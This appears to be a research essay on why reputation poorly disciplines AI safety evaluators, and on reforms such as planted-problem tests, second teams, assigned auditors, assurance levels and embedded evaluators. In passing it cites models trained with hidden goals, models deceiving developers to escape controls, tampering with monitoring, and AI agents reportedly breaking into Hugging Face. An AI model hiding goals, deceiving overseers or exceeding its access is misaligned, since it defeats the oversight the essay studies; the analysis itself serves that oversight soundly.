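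The evidence may also come too late. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects the risks from current models to remain inconsequential until shortly before they become severe. If so, evaluators will build their reputations mainly on models that couldn't have caused a catastrophe however badly anyone tested them.

Reputation may not provide enough discipline even when failures are frequent and public. Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* estimates how much reputation is worth to manufacturers, using recalls and the share-price reactions to them. Recalls are a favourable case for reputation, because everyone can see which company made the defective product. Yet reputation accounted for only 8.3% of a company's value, and the market achieved only 26% of the welfare possible if companies had put in the right amount of effort.

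These estimates depend on Jovanovic's model, and evaluators might have more at stake than manufacturers. But if 8.3% of a $100 million evaluator's value depended on its reputation, it would have $8.3 million to lose. That is much less than the $25 million needed to keep it careful in the example with frequent failures, even if the market were certain to survive.

### Can evaluators expose each other's mistakes?

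When several evaluators test the same model, one can find a danger that another missed, so readers can see who was careful without waiting for a disaster. This could greatly change an evaluator's incentives. In the earlier example, being blamed for a missed danger would cost an evaluator $20 million, but outsiders traced only 1% of missed dangers, so a miss cost it $200,000 on average.

Suppose two other evaluators also test the model, and each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the others will catch what the first one missed. If the others publish what they find, a miss now costs the first evaluator about $19 million on average.

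But the evaluators may share the same blind spots. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators also often have only "black-box" access, which lets them question a model but not examine its internal workings. Drawing on earlier research, Charnock and colleagues argue that such limits make evaluators more likely to miss dangerous capabilities, but they don't measure how many have been missed.

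If three-quarters of each evaluator's misses come from a limit all three share, the others will catch only about a quarter of what the first one misses. A miss then costs the evaluator about $5 million on average, still 25 times as much as when it tested alone. But the chance that all three miss the same danger rises from 0.8% to about 15%. Mutual checking could make evaluators much more careful about ordinary mistakes while doing almost nothing about dangers they lack the access to detect.

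Evaluators specialise, so in practice their work may not overlap much. METR and Apollo, for example, test for different things, so neither's results are a direct check on the other's.

An evaluator might also hesitate to publish a result that nobody else has found. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes Scharfstein and Stein's model of a financial adviser who wants to look competent. If everyone expects one investment to do better than another, good advisers will usually recommend it, so recommending the other makes an adviser look less competent. The adviser therefore has a reason to recommend the investment everyone expects to do better, even when the evidence favors the other. An evaluator that found a danger in an AI model widely thought to be safe could be tempted to withhold the finding for the same reason.

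### Do evaluators' staff care what their peers think?

Peers can judge how someone ran a test without waiting to see whether the model causes harm. And because people change jobs, they have reason to protect their own reputation even if their employer could survive a scandal.

Outsiders have examined METR's work in detail. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticised METR's tasks as unrealistic and the people it timed as a small, biased sample. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed its public data, and a statistician who does some work with METR agreed with part of the criticism in the comments. Some people evidently produce the information whose supply puzzled Arbel. But METR's estimates are unusually famous, and critics could check them only because METR had published some of its data.

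Career prospects also give people less reason to work hard when their results are hard to judge. Wolitzky explains this with a model by Bengt Holmström in which employers learn about a worker's ability from a series of results, each reflecting ability, effort and luck. If luck varies as much as ability does, employers give the first result a weight of one half when they revise their opinion of the worker. If luck's variance is nine times as large as ability's, the weight falls to a tenth, which removes much of the reward for effort. Other researchers can see when an AI evaluator finds a dangerous capability, but they can't easily tell a thorough search that finds nothing from a careless one.

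Peers may also reward strictness that developers dislike. Buck says Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, so losing them would be unwelcome but wouldn't threaten its survival. This is a good answer to the claim that developers who grant access can demand leniency, but it applies only to work that needs little access.

Independence can also make an assessor less credible to insiders. Buck says that AI Lab Watch, a project that graded developers, gave Google a low score for security because the company disclosed little about its security, and that this made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. Assuming the worst about undisclosed information gives developers a reason to be open, but it also lets them tell their own staff that the assessor doesn't know what is going on.

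### Why can't a heeded warning prove itself right?

If TÜV SÜD had refused to certify the Brumadinho dam and Vale had then made it safe, the dam would not have collapsed. TÜV SÜD would have had no proof that its refusal had saved anyone, and Vale could have complained about the cost. An AI evaluator that persuades a developer to delay a model or add safeguards is in the same position.

Suppose an evaluator warns about 20 models, four of which are dangerous, and developers fix all 20. No disaster follows, but none would have followed if all 20 had been harmless. People can therefore see that the warnings caused 20 delays, but not whether they prevented any disasters.

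A second evaluator approves the same 20 models without noticing the danger. If each dangerous one has a 5% chance of causing visible harm within a year, there is an 81% chance that this evaluator will also have a record of no disasters, and it will have caused no delays. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, a firm invests nothing in quality if its quality has no effect on what buyers are likely to see. An evaluator whose warnings developers always heed is close to that case.

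Evaluators can prove some warnings by demonstration. If an evaluator shows a model breaking into a test machine, the developer can repeat the attack, fix the problem and confirm that the attack no longer works. But this proves only that the model had the ability. People still have to judge whether anyone would have used it to cause a catastrophe, or whether a model might deceive people in some future situation.

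### How can reputation lead an honest expert to give bad advice?

Reputation can fail to reward honest warnings, and it can also do harm. Ely and Välimäki (2003) showed in *Bad Reputation* that an expert's wish to look good can make their advice worthless.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) explain the result in *When is Reputation Bad?* with the example of a car mechanic. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants the customer to get the right repair, while a bad one replaces every engine. Customers can see which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not whether those cars needed them.

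Suppose the right repair is worth $100 to a customer and the wrong one costs $200. An honest mechanic gains and loses the same amounts as the customer, and customers initially think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so each consecutive replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After eight in a row, the probability reaches 72%, and customers stop coming because they would lose money on average.

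Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, and the next car needs a new engine too. Replacing it would be the right repair but would drive away all future customers, while a needless tune-up would prove that the mechanic doesn't replace every engine. The tune-up leaves the mechanic $300 worse off than the right repair, and each later customer is worth $100. If customers always return to a mechanic they know is honest, the mechanic will choose the tune-up when the future business is worth more than $300, the value of three customers.

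Customers can foresee that after seven new engines, even an honest mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, so they stop coming after seven instead of eight. The mechanic then has the same reason to do the wrong repair after six, so customers stop coming after six. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, until even the first customer stays away. Without these conditions on how customers behave, some may still come, but the honest mechanic's average gain falls toward zero as the mechanic cares more about the future.

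An AI evaluator recommending a long delay is like a mechanic recommending a new engine. If developers are wary of alarmists, an evaluator that has rightly called for several delays in a row may approve the next model to show that it isn't an alarmist, even if it believes the model should be delayed. If its donors worry more about evaluators that approve everything, it may try to prove its independence by raising the alarm about a model it believes is safe.

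The problem depends on customers being free to stay away and on honest advice sometimes looking like bad advice. Ely and colleagues also show that it disappears if enough experts are known to be honest on principle. In the mechanic example, customers will come if they think the chance of finding such a mechanic is more than one in three. Honest experts can also escape the problem if they can visibly prove their honesty, such as by giving away money.

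Ely and Välimäki found that the losses can be avoided when everyone involved cares about the long run. This may help AI evaluators, because the same few developers need testing repeatedly. A developer could keep using a strict evaluator for a while to find out whether its warnings were justified. But *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) describes a related model in which the market can break down even with a long-term customer, because the adviser may lack expertise. AI evaluators may also lack expertise, since their field is so new.

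People also behave better than these models assume. In *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) tested in a laboratory experiment whether reputation can do harm, and found that it seldom did. Participants usually put their concern for other people ahead of their reputation when the two conflicted. An evaluator's staff might likewise give a justified warning even if it meant losing future work. But reputation also did less good in the experiment than theory predicts.

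## What could make reputation work better, or stand in for it?

A regulator could test how careful an evaluator is before any catastrophe by deliberately building a danger into a model, handing the model over as if it were any other, and seeing whether the evaluator finds it. Tests like this would produce evidence while there is still a market that can respond to it. Other reforms would change who hires the evaluator or give it more to lose.

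### Planting problems

Suppose a careful evaluator finds 90% of planted problems and a lax one finds 60%. Each problem an evaluator finds multiplies the odds that it is careful by 1.5, and each one it misses divides them by four. If the evaluator really is careful, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

0.9 × ln(1.5) − 0.1 × ln(4) ≈ 0.226

per test. The odds of 19 that mean 95% confidence have a logarithm of about 2.94, so getting there from 50% takes about 13 tests on average. A lax evaluator would give itself away in nine or ten. In the earlier rare-failure example, an observer needed about 7,360 clean engagements.

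Planted problems also allow a smaller loss of business to keep an evaluator careful. When only a rare disaster could expose an evaluator that saves $1 million by being lax, its reputation had to be worth $2.5 billion. If every engagement contained a planted problem, being lax would raise the chance of a miss by 30 percentage points, so losing about $3.3 million in business for each miss would be enough. If one engagement in ten contained a planted problem, each miss would have to cost about $33 million.

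In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. A miss can therefore reflect poor access instead of carelessness, so a fair comparison of evaluators would give them all the same access.

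Planted problems may not resemble real ones, because people can plant only the problems they have thought of. A tendency to deceive that arises by accident in training might also be harder to find than one researchers put there. The 90% would then overstate the share of real problems the evaluator catches. The score would still be useful for ranking evaluators if those that find more planted problems also find more real ones, but nobody has shown that they do.

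An evaluator that can recognise planted problems could be careful only with those. KPMG's staff did something similar when they learned which audits the inspectors would examine. Hiding the tests is harder in AI, because there are so few frontier models that an unfamiliar one would stand out. The regulator would need a developer's help to disguise a test, and that developer might tip off an evaluator it liked.

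Thirteen separate tests would also be expensive. A cheaper method is to plant several small problems in one engagement, such as doctored records among thousands of real test runs. That would show whether the evaluator reads the records, which matters because Irregular's breaches went unnoticed for months. It would show much less about whether the evaluator can find a hidden ability.

### Second teams and near misses

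A second team can look for real problems that the first one missed. Suppose 30% of models have a serious problem, a careful evaluator misses 10% of these problems, a lax one misses 40%, and a second team finds 90% of whatever the first missed. If the second team rechecks every model, laxity raises the chance of exposure by about eight percentage points, so saving $1 million by being lax is no longer worthwhile if exposure would cost the evaluator more than about $12 million. If the second team rechecks one model in ten, chosen at random, that threshold rises to about $123 million, but the checks add only about 10% to the cost of testing.

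The second team needs more time or deeper access than the first to avoid missing the same problems, which makes each check more expensive. It also has to come from a different organisation. The accountants' institute AICPA and the AI certifier AIUC recently announced a joint service that includes retesting AI agents every quarter, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Unless another firm does the retesting, it will show whether the agent has changed but little about whether the first assessment was careless.

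Near misses are mistakes that someone catches before they do harm. In American aviation, pilots and other staff can report theirs in confidence to the space agency NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for accidental violations they report promptly. These protections encourage people to admit mistakes but keep the public from learning who made them. Confidential reporting can therefore make a whole industry more careful without helping anyone choose a careful firm. If evaluators had to publish their near misses under their own names, they would probably report fewer of them, though the public would learn more about each one reported.

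The new state laws on incident reporting apply to developers. From 2028, Illinois will require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, for example when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Such a report would help people judge an evaluator only if someone checked who had tested the model and what they had concluded.

That takes time and access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had a total of six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

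### Inspecting the auditors

American audit firms used to review each other's work. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a critical one, even though firms chose their own reviewers, which gave clients a reason to ignore the results. This is some of the best evidence that clients will act on signs of an auditor's quality before any scandal.

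After Enron's collapse, Congress gave the PCAOB the job of inspecting the auditors of listed companies. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that clients did not respond to its reports as they had to the earlier peer reviews, even though an independent inspector should produce more credible evidence. The reports list faulty audits without giving the firm an overall grade. Inspectors often choose risky audits, so the share they find faulty doesn't show how good a firm's work is on average. The PCAOB also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

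Clients seem to have noticed a clearer signal in 2007, when the PCAOB publicly disciplined a Big Four firm for the first time. The firm was Deloitte, and Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015) found that it then had more trouble than its rivals keeping clients and raising fees.

Inspections can also work even when clients pay no attention to them. Some countries have let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the United States, while others have refused. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection gave more going concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls than auditors who were not. The threat of inspection apparently made them stricter, whether or not it affected their reputation.

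Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. They also want developers, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of how good each auditor is. The PCAOB's experience suggests that the new body should publish grades that readers can compare. But it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the evaluators it inspects, and some of its inspectors might hope to work for them later.

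### Taking the choice away from the client

Better evidence about evaluators won't help if the people choosing them want leniency. In the earlier example of a rating agency with four clients, one lenient rating gained the agency $250,000 because it made the client more likely to stay. If somebody else chose the agency, the client could no longer reward leniency by staying, and the gain would disappear.

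Mathis and colleagues proposed such an arrangement for credit ratings and called it platform-pays. A company that wanted a rating would pay a central platform, such as an exchange, and the platform would choose the agency and pay it a fee that didn't depend on the rating. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to structured securities. The final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it.

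The best evidence for assigned auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories. They paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories polluted less.

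Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Each firm's reputation was the same in both cases, so the incentives must have made the difference. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because it introduced all of them together. Pollution is also easier to measure a second time than an AI model's tendency to deceive.

The repeat measurements may have been essential. Assigning auditors removes their reason to please the client, but they can still save effort, and if work is assigned by lottery, careful auditors get no more of it than lax ones. Whoever assigns the work therefore needs some other way to tell careful auditors from lax ones, such as planting problems to see who finds them.

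*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a shared fund for AI evaluations. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that a leading company's contribution would be about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them so that none became too close to one developer.

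Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit lasting several months would cost about $1 million or more, so money would not be the main obstacle. But developers would control access, and could make a strict evaluator wait months for an unreleased model. Koivula and Tlaie want penalties for developers that retaliate and a protected channel for reporting interference. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, start the fund, which could give the Forum some influence over the fund's first rules.

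In November 2026, a California state report written with a panel of outside experts recommended licensing AI auditors and considering whether officials should assign them to developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that METR employee Rif Saurous had told a state senate hearing a month earlier that evaluators were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. METR takes pride in its independence, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. Auditors would also have to give state regulators their findings without redactions, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposals won't be binding unless legislators pass them.

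### Bonds and deferred fees

An evaluator with a small reputation could post a cash bond that it would lose after a failure. But no evaluator could raise the $2.5 billion needed in the rare-failure example. Like legal liability, the bond would also deter only failures that left someone able to collect.

A bond could be much smaller if the evaluator forfeited part of it for each planted problem it missed. With one planted problem in every engagement, the penalty per miss needed to deter an evaluator from saving $1 million through lax work is again about $3.3 million. A lax evaluator would lose $1.33 million per engagement on average. A careful one would still lose about $330,000 on average, because it misses a tenth of the problems. It would have to charge that much more to break even, and developers or donors would end up paying. A small non-profit might go bankrupt after two unlucky misses,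 however careful it was.

A client could instead hold back part of the fee and keep it if a failure is traced to lax evaluation. Suppose an evaluator charges $1 million, half of it deferred for five years, and could save $200,000 by being lax. If laxity adds five percentage points to the chance of a failure within that time, and outsiders trace four in five failures, being lax costs the evaluator an average of $20,000 in deferred fees. If laxity adds only 0.05 percentage points, the average loss is $200. Both losses are far too small to deter laxity, and waiting for payment is harder for new evaluators with little money.

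### Four levels of assurance

When an evaluator finds nothing wrong, readers also need to know how thoroughly it was able to look. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. The table gives their January 2026 estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly questioning one system from outside | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
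| 2 | Months, with internal documents, interviews and some access to the models' workings | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with several independent teams and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

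They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote. At level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit, and an oversight body could inspect it.

The levels are meant to keep a true finding from misleading people. An evaluator might correctly report that a developer's public chatbot is safe while the developer's own staff use a more dangerous version with fewer safeguards. If the evaluator also stated the level, readers would know that nobody had looked at that version.

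The levels would also make one kind of laxity easier to spot, because an evaluator that spent three weeks questioning a model could not plausibly claim level 2. But careful and lax audits at the same level could still look identical, because the label only describes what the evaluator had the chance to find. Readers would need other evidence to judge how well it used that chance.

### What the new rules require

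The table shows where the main American measures stood in early December 2026, and what each would tell outsiders about the evaluator's own work.

| Measure | Status | Evidence about the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; yearly audits start in 2028 | State officials see the full reports, but nobody has to test the auditor |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; auditors must register from 2029 | The auditor's certifications and methods; removal from the register for violations |
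| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by May 2027 | Expertise at the time of approval, then yearly reports on methods and funding |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | None required |

The Illinois law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor to check that they follow it. According to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the attorney general and the state's emergency agency receive the full audit reports, while the public gets redacted summaries. Because these officials see every auditor's full report, they could compare the auditors' work, though the law doesn't require them to.

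Jeremy Kudon, who represents AI startups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for small companies, Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports. But the revenue threshold exempts small companies, and even a $1 million audit would cost the smallest covered company only 0.2% of its revenue. The technology trade group TechNet made a stronger objection, telling legislators that private auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Legislators later clarified who could be an auditor and what an audit should include. Without a common standard, though, outsiders will still find it hard to say that an auditor fell short.

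California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. Under AB 1405, auditors may not check their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This record-keeping rule could matter more for reputation than the state's register of auditors, because it makes investigators more likely to trace a failure to the right firm. If a danger surfaces in 2035, they could check whether an auditor overlooked it in 2030.

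SB 813 sets up a voluntary, more demanding tier of approved auditors. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a court may treat an audit under this law as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers a reason to buy an audit, but not necessarily a strict one. How strict the audits are therefore depends largely on how hard it is for auditors to win and keep the state's approval.

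Under the White House accord, six companies promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator check their safety controls and report to a committee of the board. Desai objects that the accord doesn't say who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these points out. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies are due to meet regularly to agree on standards, so these audit clients will help decide what counts as a good audit.

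### Evaluators inside the companies

In October, Anthropic began carrying out its September pledge on embedded evaluators. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, though it can insist on narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to them.

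Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant commercial dealings with the labs they assess. Congress tried to remove this conflict of interest from financial auditing after Enron.

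OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators, on narrower terms. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the team and choose which employees they talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

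One of the four is Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but the chance to be bought by a client for billions could tempt an evaluator far more than any fee.

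Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement. This right helps readers distinguish a careless evaluator from one from which OpenAI withheld information, which they usually couldn't do before.

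None of these agreements appears to provide for checks on the embedded evaluators' own work. The closest example is a six-week pilot at OpenAI in which Transluce, a research lab, will examine how well the company's alignment tests detect deception and manipulation. The pilot will assess OpenAI's evaluation methods rather than those of the embedded evaluators.
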